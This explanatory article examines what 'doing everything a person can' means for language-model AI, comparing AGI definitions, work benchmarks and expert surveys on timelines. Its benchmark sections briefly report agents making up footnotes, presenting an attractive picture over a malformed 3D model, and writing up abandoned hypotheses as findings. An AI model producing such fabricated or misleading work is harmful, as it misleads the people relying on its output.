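# When language models might do everything a person can do, and whether the last 20 percent of work is harder

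## What it means for a model to do everything a person can

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies train them on very large collections of text and sell them as assistants that answer questions, write software and do a growing amount of office work. Researchers and forecasters have tried to estimate when systems built on language models will be able to do everything people do.

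Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though the term has no agreed meaning. *AGI*, an overview of definitions by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives the common meaning as a system that matches or exceeds people "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". An early definition, from 1997, covered any system usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. A system could meet either definition without being able to do everything a person can. A popular claim about this gap is that language models can already do about 80 percent of what people do, and that the last 20 percent will take disproportionate time and effort. The 80 percent figure needs testing, which first requires specifying what it is a percentage of.

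### From predicting text to doing tasks

In training, the model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might follow. A procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After many repetitions, developers train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

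A language model's output is still mostly text, which has no effect until something acts on it. An agent is a language model together with software that acts on the model's output. Suppose a firm asks an agent to chase unpaid bills. The model produces a command to open the accounts. The software runs that command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next command, perhaps a search for a customer's address. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is finished, or until the budget runs out. In principle, an agent can attempt anything that a person does through a screen and a keyboard. Without a robot, it cannot wire a new house, which is one of the 39 tasks for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts from AI researchers.

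### Task coverage

Task coverage is the share of a stated set of human tasks that an AI system can do at a stated quality, success rate and cost. The remaining tasks are those in the set that the system cannot yet do to that standard. The percentage depends on those three thresholds, on which tasks are in the set, and on how much each task counts.

The set of tasks could be all human work, only cognitive work, or only work that consists of reading and writing text. Each narrower set tends to raise the percentage that a system built on a language model can do, even if the system stays the same. The meaning of "cognitive" also varies. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) counts any part of a job as cognitive if someone could do it remotely or if the human brain does it. This includes part of a plumber's work, such as making sense of what the plumber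 sees. A forecaster who instead excludes whole occupations as physical would leave out all of the plumber's work.

Nobody has a complete list of the tasks people do. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, mainly complains that people predict AI that can do everything humans do, yet hardly anyone has tried to describe what humans do. One of its examples is planning a child's summer, which means tracking hundreds of constraints (camp dates, age limits, holidays, the schedules of friends and carers) while holding slow conversations with several people at once. The essay's judgements of what AI could not do are now out of date, but the measurement problem remains, because a benchmark can only sample tasks that somebody has thought to write down and knows how to mark. Davidson adds that the economy keeps producing new tasks, and that AI will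 produce some of them. To deal with this, he weights each task by its economic value in 2020.

Quality and success rate are easy to confuse. Quality is the standard a result must meet, such as that of a typical worker or a top expert, and the success rate is the share of attempts that meet it. If a system drafts contracts as well as a senior lawyer nine times in ten but invents a clause the tenth time, whether it "can draft contracts" depends on the success rate the user requires. It can also depend on how much money is available to spend, because a system can often do better with more attempts and more computation.

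### One job, three percentages

An invented example shows the effect of weighting. An office manager at a small building firm works 40 hours a week on ten tasks. Eight are routine: answering mail, booking appointments, drafting letters, entering invoices, checking timesheets, ordering supplies, taking minutes and preparing a weekly cost report. The other two are settling disputes with clients and negotiating with subcontractors. The hourly pay in the table is what the firm would have to offer someone hired to do only that kind of work.

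| Tasks | Number | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks (the AI system can do all of them) | 8 | 20 | $30 | $600 |
| Settling disputes | 1 | 8 | $70 | $560 |
| Negotiating | 1 | 12 | $70 | $840 |
| Whole job | 10 | 40 | $50 on average | $2,000 |

The system covers eight of the ten tasks, or 80 percent by count. Those eight tasks take 20 of the 40 hours and account for $600 of the $2,000 in wages, so the same system covers 50 percent of the work by hours and 30 percent by wages.

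If the next version of the system can also settle disputes, coverage rises to 90 percent by count, 70 percent by hours and 58 percent by wages. The one remaining task is a tenth of the list but accounts for 42 percent of the pay. Another weakness of counting is that the result depends on how finely the work is divided. Splitting "negotiating" into five smaller tasks lowers the original system's coverage from 80 percent to 57 percent (8 of 14), even though the system hasn't changed.

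The remaining tasks in this example take more time and pay better, but that doesn't make them *harder* for an AI system. In another job, the two remaining tasks might take only ten minutes a week. Still, it may be quite wrong to assume that 80 percent of tasks account for 80 percent of the payroll.

### Five definitions of the end point

Forecasters have had to write down what they are forecasting, and their wordings differ on nearly all of these choices.

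The survey by Grace and colleagues uses two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines can do every task without human help, to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

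An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would seem to bring full automation of labor (FAOL) with it, or nearly so. But respondents put FAOL about 70 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Among other explanations, they suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not "task", or may take FAOL to mean that employers have actually adopted the machines, even though the survey told them to consider only whether it was feasible.

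Professional readers make mistakes here too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the survey's own wording. It also gives an older and far less demanding definition of HLMI, from a 2016 paper, under which machines need only "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

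Davidson's end point is AI that can "readily perform" roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. By his definition, AI can readily perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work so that the AI can do it, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. He distinguishes this from automating the task, which also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace everyone now doing it.

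AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group, includes a milestone called top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". According to a footnote in the original post, this means a system that could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States if it appeared today and had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do all of those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing power. When the group later updated its forecasts, a reader of its blog reasonably argued that the definition is useless without a figure for "virtually", and compared it to predicting a spaceship that goes "almost" at the speed of light, where 99 percent is much harder to reach than 98.

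The fifth definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists and practised forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Its inference cost, meaning the cost of running the trained model and not of training it, may be at most five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same post has another wording, top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which is stricter on quality and vaguer on the share.)

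| Definition | Tasks in the set | Quality | Cost or resources | What people may still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Only what requires being human |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Only what requires being human |
| Davidson's "readily perform" | Roughly all cognitive tasks | As good as a professional | Profitable to set up, within a year | Physical work |
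| TED-AI | 95 percent of US remote jobs | At least as good as top experts | Any tenth of the jobs on half of US AI computing power | 5 percent of remote jobs; all other jobs |
| LEAP's AGI | 90 percent of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times the cost of human labour | Up to a tenth of those tasks in each occupation; physical work |

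Only HLMI and FAOL cover all human work. Davidson's definition excludes physical work but includes the last cognitive tasks, though the word "roughly" allows some exceptions. TED-AI and LEAP's AGI also exclude some cognitive work, and if the last tasks are the hard ones, they will be among the work excluded. That work can be a large part of a job. A system that does everything in the office manager's job except negotiate with subcontractors covers nine of the ten tasks. If one counts tasks, which LEAP's wording permits, the system meets the 90 percent requirement for that occupation while 42 percent of the pay still goes to a person.

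The definitions differ just as widely on cost. HLMI requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, so its date depends on the task that is most expensive to automate. LEAP would let a system cost up to $10,000 for the office manager's $2,000 week. A system could therefore count as AGI by the panel's definition even if no employer could save money by replacing anyone with it.

None of the five includes a success rate. Presumably a machine that fails at a job more often than a person does has not outperformed that person, but the reader still has to judge how reliable the machine must be, which is a particular problem for work in which one failure in a hundred is a disaster.

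Some percentages attached to AGI measure something other than the share of tasks a system can do. Sarma and colleagues describe a framework that scores AI systems on ten domains of human cognition, such as memory and reasoning, and gives GPT-5, a model from August 2025, 57 percent. That score is not evidence that GPT-5 could do 57 percent of anyone's job. Sarma and colleagues also separate three things that forecasts often blur: a capability existing somewhere, organisations using it widely, and society visibly changing as a result. The five definitions above all concern capability, although LEAP also requires the system to be on sale. Sarma and colleagues think such differences explain much of the apparent disagreement about dates, but not all of it. People in the same organisation who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

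### Time horizons and log-odds

Because full coverage is hard to measure directly, many forecasts rest on a narrower measure called a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR publishes the best-known series of these measurements, mostly on software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 METR put the 80 percent time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. On software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, then, the model succeeds about four times in five, though it may take only minutes to do them.

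A model with a finite time horizon, however long, still falls short of doing everything a person can. In the interpretation AI Futures Project calls natural, a model has horizon X if coding tasks much longer than X are better left to a human and much shorter ones are better left to the model. A horizon that grows exponentially therefore always leaves some longer tasks to people, however quickly it doubles. For example, doubling three hours ten times gives about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, which is still too short for a five-year project. The group's forecasters expect AI eventually to do better than people at coding tasks of any length, so they conclude that the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

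Forecasters also disagree about how long a time horizon is long enough. The group's main milestone for programming is the automated coder, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, use the same model, but Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80 percent time horizon this would take is 1 year and Lifland's is 125 years. Lifland explains in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog that Kokotajlo thinks a lower success rate would be enough, and that they count the hours differently when many people work on a task in parallel.

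Success rates near 0 and 100 percent are hard to compare because a small change in the figure can be a large change in practice. Going from 98 to 99 percent, for example, halves the number of failures. Log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, correct for this. An 80 percent success rate is four successes for each failure, so its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. A 50 percent rate has log-odds of 0, and a 100 percent rate has infinite log-odds. Going from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.7, about the same as going from 50 to 67 percent, because both roughly double the ratio of successes to failures. Whether equal steps in log-odds take equal amounts of time, money or computation is an empirical question.

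## How much of human work language models can do now

To measure how close AI systems are to doing 80 percent of what people do, researchers have given agents samples of paid work and counted how many results passed. Scores depend heavily on the sample. In February 2026, the best models scored 74 percent on one collection of professional computer work and 4 percent on another.

### Tasks that arrive with everything supplied

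The 74 percent comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test OpenAI built. It covers 44 occupations with large total wages and mostly digital work, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US output. Professionals from those occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

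For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled results from the professional and the models. The blinding wasn't perfect, since the Grok model occasionally referred to itself by name. In the first round, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026), who reviewed several such tests for the research organisation Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties.

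Results for newer models are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, runs an adapted version of the tasks but reports Elo ratings, which compare models with one another and don't show what share of the tasks a model can do. It rated GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September 2026, about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means Astra would win about 44 percent of direct comparisons with Sol. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model is state of the art on professional work.

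The 74 percent is a share of graded comparisons, which is not quite the same as a share of tasks. In the original study, three experts graded each of three attempts at a task, and the figure pools all the results. A model that beat the professional three times in four on every task would score about the same as one that always won on three quarters of the tasks and always lost on the rest, but only the second would leave a clear set of tasks that professionals still do better. The grades also depend partly on taste, since two experts who graded the same pair of outputs agreed only 71 percent of the time.

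The bigger limitation is that each GDPval prompt supplies the full context and the files the task needs. The model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. At work, people can spend much of their effort finding out what the task is. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context. GDPval also leaves out work that involves extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. In the office manager example, excluding work that involves communication would remove both tasks the AI system could not do, so the system would get a perfect score while 70 percent of the pay still went to a person.

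### Whole projects and long workflows

The 4 percent comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI gathered 240 projects of the kind freelancers sell online. Most were jobs that freelancers had already done for clients, and each came with a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. One client wanted an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover. Another wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. On average, a project took the freelancer 28.9 hours (the median was 11.5) and cost $633.

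Trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. A project counts as completed if the agent's version satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch in October 2025 completed 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. In October 2026 Scale Labs listed Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 and Fable 5.1 at 17.92. Those scores correspond to 51, 50 and 43 of the 240 projects, up from six for the best agent at launch.

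Part of this rise may come from better testing. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, larger budgets, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But Brand and Burnham point out that the longer time limit and extra software were already in place when Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent. Better models therefore probably account for most of the later increase, though the critic could also have contributed.

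*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, consists of 108 workflows in which an agent operates a desktop computer. The median workflow takes a skilled person 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file a travel expense claim by reading the policy, matching receipts in an email account against bank charges, finding employee details in an old report, and taking account of a new email that arrives partway through. Programs check the final state of the files and accounts against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and a language model judges the parts that ordinary code can't check.

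When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the workflows and earned 54.8 percent of the available credit. The second figure is the right comparison for later partial-credit scores. Opus 4.8 had also scored 83.5 percent on a version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. Depending on which benchmark they chose, someone could have used the same model's results that month to argue that agents covered four fifths of computer use or one fifth.

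Agents failed by losing track of stated constraints, missing information that arrived while they were working, guessing when they should have asked the user, and skipping the final check. The failures rarely involved clicking the wrong button. Agents spent less than 7 percent of their effort correcting mistakes.

A similar gap between partial and complete success appears on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional workflows from 55 sub-industries. The top model on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9 percent of 122 public tasks but scores 77.4 percent overall, which presumably includes partial credit.

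### Work that nobody has turned into a test

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) was more informal than these tests. An Epoch researcher tried to hand over three of the staff's real tasks to AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and counted a task as done only if the result was good enough to use.

The models passed none of the three tasks. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the copy's predictions differed greatly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from supplied survey data. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start again. The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's website, a tedious job that takes a person about two hours.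 Claude's browser extension struggled to copy and paste the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the text into Substack but made up the footnotes.

The researcher expected AI to have an even chance of succeeding at the web page by late 2027, the publishing job by mid-2028 and the article around the end of 2028, and put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 5 or 10 percent for each. The trial is weak evidence about what agents can do today, because it relies on one person's judgements about models that have since had several successors, and the researcher chose the tasks because they looked difficult for AI. Its most useful result may be that AI did worst on the clerical task, which is not the one people would find hardest.

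*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test of the same kind, using newer models. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so they couldn't look up the findings online. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, graphics processors for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

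The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with hypotheses much like the original authors'. They tested these hypotheses on small datasets, some hand-picked and some artificial, abandoned them when the results were poor, and wrote up the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding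 caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the failures recurred.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but consider the papers too poor for bias to explain the rejections. The agents completed most of the steps of a research project (reading, coding, running experiments, fixing machines, writing up) but produced no paper good enough to publish, so how much of the work they can do depends on whether one counts steps or publishable papers.

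### Why the measurements disagree

| Test | Human time per task | Who or what judges | First best result | Latest published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours (mean) | Experts in the occupation | 47.6% as good or better (October 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours (mean) | Trained evaluators | 2.5% of projects (October 2025) | 21.25% (October 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours (median) | Mostly automatic checks | 20.6% fully completed (June 2026) | No later comparable score |
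| Epoch AI's trial | From 2 hours to several days | The researcher | 0 of 3 tasks (February 2026) | One-off |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Months | Authors of the original papers | 0 of 2 papers (2026) | One-off |

Task length is a weaker guide than one might expect to which tasks agents can do. Brand and Burnham also examined APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor with tasks for investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. These tasks take a professional about two hours, less than a third of the GDPval average, yet in February 2026 the best model scored 30 percent on them and 74 percent on GDPval. In APEX-Agents, the model has to find what it needs in a file system full of duplicates and unrelated projects, while GDPval supplies only the relevant files. Mercor's task writers had also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the cluttered files may not account for the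 whole gap.

The Center for AI Safety checked whether agents did worse on longer projects in the Remote Labor Index. Success did not fall as the freelancer's hours rose, and may even have risen slightly. Agents could not do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon assumes that longer tasks are harder, so it fits these projects poorly. Length did matter on OSWorld 2.0, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of workflows shorter than 45 minutes and none longer than 163 minutes. One plausible explanation is that a longer office workflow has more steps that depend on one another, so an early mistake can ruin everything after it, whereas a long animation job may only have more detail to get through.

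Tests also differ in the quality they require. GDPval compares a model with a professional who has well over a decade of experience, so a report that loses the comparison might still be good enough for many employers. Epoch's researcher thought Claude's article was readable, but it failed because it had to be publishable. A test that accepted any usable draft would give higher coverage in both cases. Partial credit raises the figure further. For example, OSWorld 2.0 gives points for a half-finished expense claim, which wouldn't be reimbursed.

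Replacing the human judges can change the result as much as replacing the model. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on earlier models. The automated judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, while people scored it at 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are bad at operating professional software, whether they are producing the work or judging it.

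Tests also leave out some kinds of work. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues kept 43 of 64 categories of freelance work. They excluded physical labour, projects whose results take time to appear, and projects that involve dealing with people, such as customer service and tutoring (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Such exclusions probably make the share of work that models can do look higher than it is. But the evaluators also needed results they could inspect in a web browser, so the sample favoured video, design and 3D modelling, where language models are weaker than they are with text. The index could therefore understate what agents can do in an ordinary office job.

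GDPval counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. If the 74 percent applied to all the digital work in an occupation that only just qualified, it would amount to 44 percent of the whole occupation, before subtracting the conversations and tacit knowledge that the test also leaves out. None of the five measurements includes physical work.

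### What people use the models for

Wide use of language models is some evidence that they can do many kinds of work, but it is an imperfect measure of ability. Epoch AI cites the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on what people do with Claude, and the study *How People Use ChatGPT* as evidence that use varies greatly between occupations. Because such records count requests, they include tasks the models handle badly and omit tasks the models could do well but nobody gives them.

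People can use AI heavily even when it can't do their work. By early 2026, Epoch's researcher was using GPT-5.2 as their default search engine and guessed that they used AI more than 99 percent of people do, yet agents could not finish any of the three tasks in the trial. Patwardhan and colleagues note that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through the economy after people had shown that they worked, so low usage is poor evidence that a model can't do a job.

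### Which 80 percent has support

The evidence best supports a narrow version of the claim, limited to digital work where somebody has specified the task, supplied the files and asked for a document or something similar. On such tasks, the best models of early 2026 matched or beat an experienced professional in about three out of four comparisons. Today's models may well have passed 80 percent, though the relative scores that Artificial Analysis publishes can't confirm it. Brand and Burnham think that even a perfect score on tests like this would not mean AI could do the jobs the tasks came from. They expect people in those jobs to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

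The evidence also gives some support to a claim about parts of tasks. The best agent scores 77 percent overall on Agents' Last Exam, and agents got through most of the steps in the research experiment. The evidence does not support the same claim about whole pieces of work. Agents complete about a fifth of the freelance projects and pass fewer than half of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, and they completed about a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows at launch. Nobody has measured a percentage for everything people do, including physical work and dealing with other people.

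In these tests, much of what agents fail to do is part of tasks they can mostly do. They fail to notice that a requirement has changed, ask a question, check the result, or abandon an approach that isn't working. An agent can therefore do most of the steps in every task on a list without finishing any of them. The popular claim instead treats the last 20 percent as a separate set of tasks that AI can't do yet.

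## What surveys and forecasting platforms expect

Nobody has measured what share of all human work AI systems can do, so many forecasts of when they will do the rest are expert judgements. In surveys since 2023, the median dates by which machines will be able to do all or nearly all of the work asked about range from 2042 to 2116. Much of that spread comes from how the questions were worded.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

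AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Respondents put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. They put the chance of full automation of labour (FAOL), meaning machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, at 10 percent by 2037 and 50 percent by 2116.

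Grace and colleagues calculated these years by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them estimated how long it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. The average curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) passes 50 percent in 2047. The answers varied with the form of the question. People who supplied the years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who supplied the probabilities put it 34 years away.

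AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved to 2042 and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) to 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| Survey round | 50 percent chance of HLMI | 50 percent chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
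|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The fourth round is already dated, because its respondents answered the year before OpenAI published the first GDPval results. It also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. About 10 percent of the 19,874 people invited replied, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them. A low response rate can distort the results if people with strong views about advanced AI are more likely to reply. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents, sending many reminders and keeping the topic out of the invitation.

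In all four survey rounds, respondents have predicted full automation of labor (FAOL) more than fifty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This gap is hard to defend as a forecast, because occupations consist of tasks, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues offer several explanations for the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts in their data and do not choose between them. The gap may be a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently when it is worded differently, or respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The two questions were also introduced differently. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck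 drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and estimate when that would happen.

The assumption about disruption probably explains little, since respondents would have to expect a catastrophe big enough to delay automation by decades. The preliminary questions seem a more likely explanation. Respondents who have just picked the occupation that machines will find hardest have it in mind when they are asked about all occupations, while those who read "every task" in the HLMI question may think of ordinary tasks and forget the awkward ones. If so, the HLMI dates are too early, because they neglect the tasks that would be automated last. But picking an occupation could also lead respondents to give it too much weight, in which case the FAOL dates are too late, and the survey results don't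 show which error explains the gap.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reexamined the individual answers from the 2023 survey. Among respondents who supplied the years, the median answer for a 50 percent chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL, so averaging did not create the gap. But averaging does make the FAOL date misleading. The probabilities that respondents' curves gave to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. The average of these two groups reaches 50 percent in roughly 2116, a date that may reflect hardly anyone's opinion.

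Adamczewski prefers to pool the two questions and take medians, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He does this because the HLMI date gets far more publicity than the FAOL date, so readers usually hear only the earlier half of the result. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. The range of opinion is at least as informative as the pooled date. A quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1 percent, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent.

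The 2023 survey has some indirect evidence on the last fifth of tasks. Respondents thought that 33 of the 39 specific tasks on the list, or 85 percent, had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected every task to be feasible by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, which are 14 and 83 years after the end of that ten-year period. The list is not a fair sample of human work (it includes assembling Lego and winning at the video game *Angry Birds*), so 85 percent of the list is not 85 percent of all tasks. Still, the respondents as a group expected most of the listed tasks to be feasible fairly soon, and all tasks and occupations much later.

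Grace and colleagues also asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that pace in a straight line, which assumes that the last stretch is no slower than the rest, gives a median of 19 years to human level. The direct forecast for HLMI was only slightly longer, at 24 years, so respondents who answered about tasks seem to have expected either little slowing at the end or faster progress to make up for it. (Of all respondents, 60 percent said progress in their area had sped up during their careers, and 17 percent said it had slowed.) The FAOL forecast was 93 years, which does imply a very long last stretch.

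### What a 2018 survey implied about the last tenth

In a smaller, older survey, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked directly about the last tasks (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). In the summer of 2018, they asked people at three AI conferences what share of human tasks AI systems could do as well as a typical human. They defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, including physical ones, and received 164 complete responses.

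Some questions allowed any collection of AI systems to divide up the tasks, while others required one broadly capable system to do them all. The median answers were in years from 2018, and the table shows them as calendar years.

| Share of paid tasks | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent, any collection of systems | 2023 | 2028 | 2047 |
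| 90 percent, any collection of systems | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 90 percent, one broad system | 2033 | 2051 | 2078 |
| 99 percent, any collection of systems | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| 99 percent, one broad system | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |

If any collection of systems could be used, the respondents expected it to take 10 years to cover half of all tasks, 25 years to cover 90 percent and 50 years to cover 99 percent. Coverage would grow by 40 percentage points between 2028 and 2043, or 2.7 points a year, but by only nine points between 2043 and 2068, or 0.36 points a year, about a seventh of the earlier pace.

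The respondents expected coverage to take 15 years to rise from 50 to 90 percent of tasks, and another 25 years to reach 99 percent. Percentages exaggerate this slowdown, so the forecast supports the idea that the last tasks take disproportionate time less strongly than it first appears to. The ratio of covered to remaining tasks grows ninefold in the first period and elevenfold in the second. In log-odds, the logarithm of that ratio, the forecast pace falls only by about a third, from 0.15 a year to 0.10, which is fairly close to steady progress. Even steady progress in log-odds makes each further percentage point near the top take much longer.

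Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not ask about 80 percent, but if the share of tasks covered rises evenly in log-odds between their medians for 50 and 90 percent, it reaches 80 percent in about 2038, twenty years after the survey. Going from 80 to 99 percent then takes another thirty years. These are group medians, so they may not match any one person's view of how progress will go. They also don't weight tasks by hours or wages, and they leave out the final one percent.

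Some respondents doubted that AI would ever do 99 percent of paid tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never", and 15 of the 164 respondents gave such an answer to both versions of the 99 percent question. Of those 15, eight also did so for 90 percent of tasks done by one broad system, six for 90 percent done by any collection of systems, and five for 50 percent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues seem to have left these answers out of the numerical analysis, which would make the medians for 99 percent somewhat earlier than if they had included everyone.

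The same people also estimated the share of tasks covered at fixed dates, with medians of 21.5 percent in 2018, 40 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2028. These medians don't quite fit their other answers, which gave only an even chance of covering half of all tasks by 2028, so the form of the question again changed the result.

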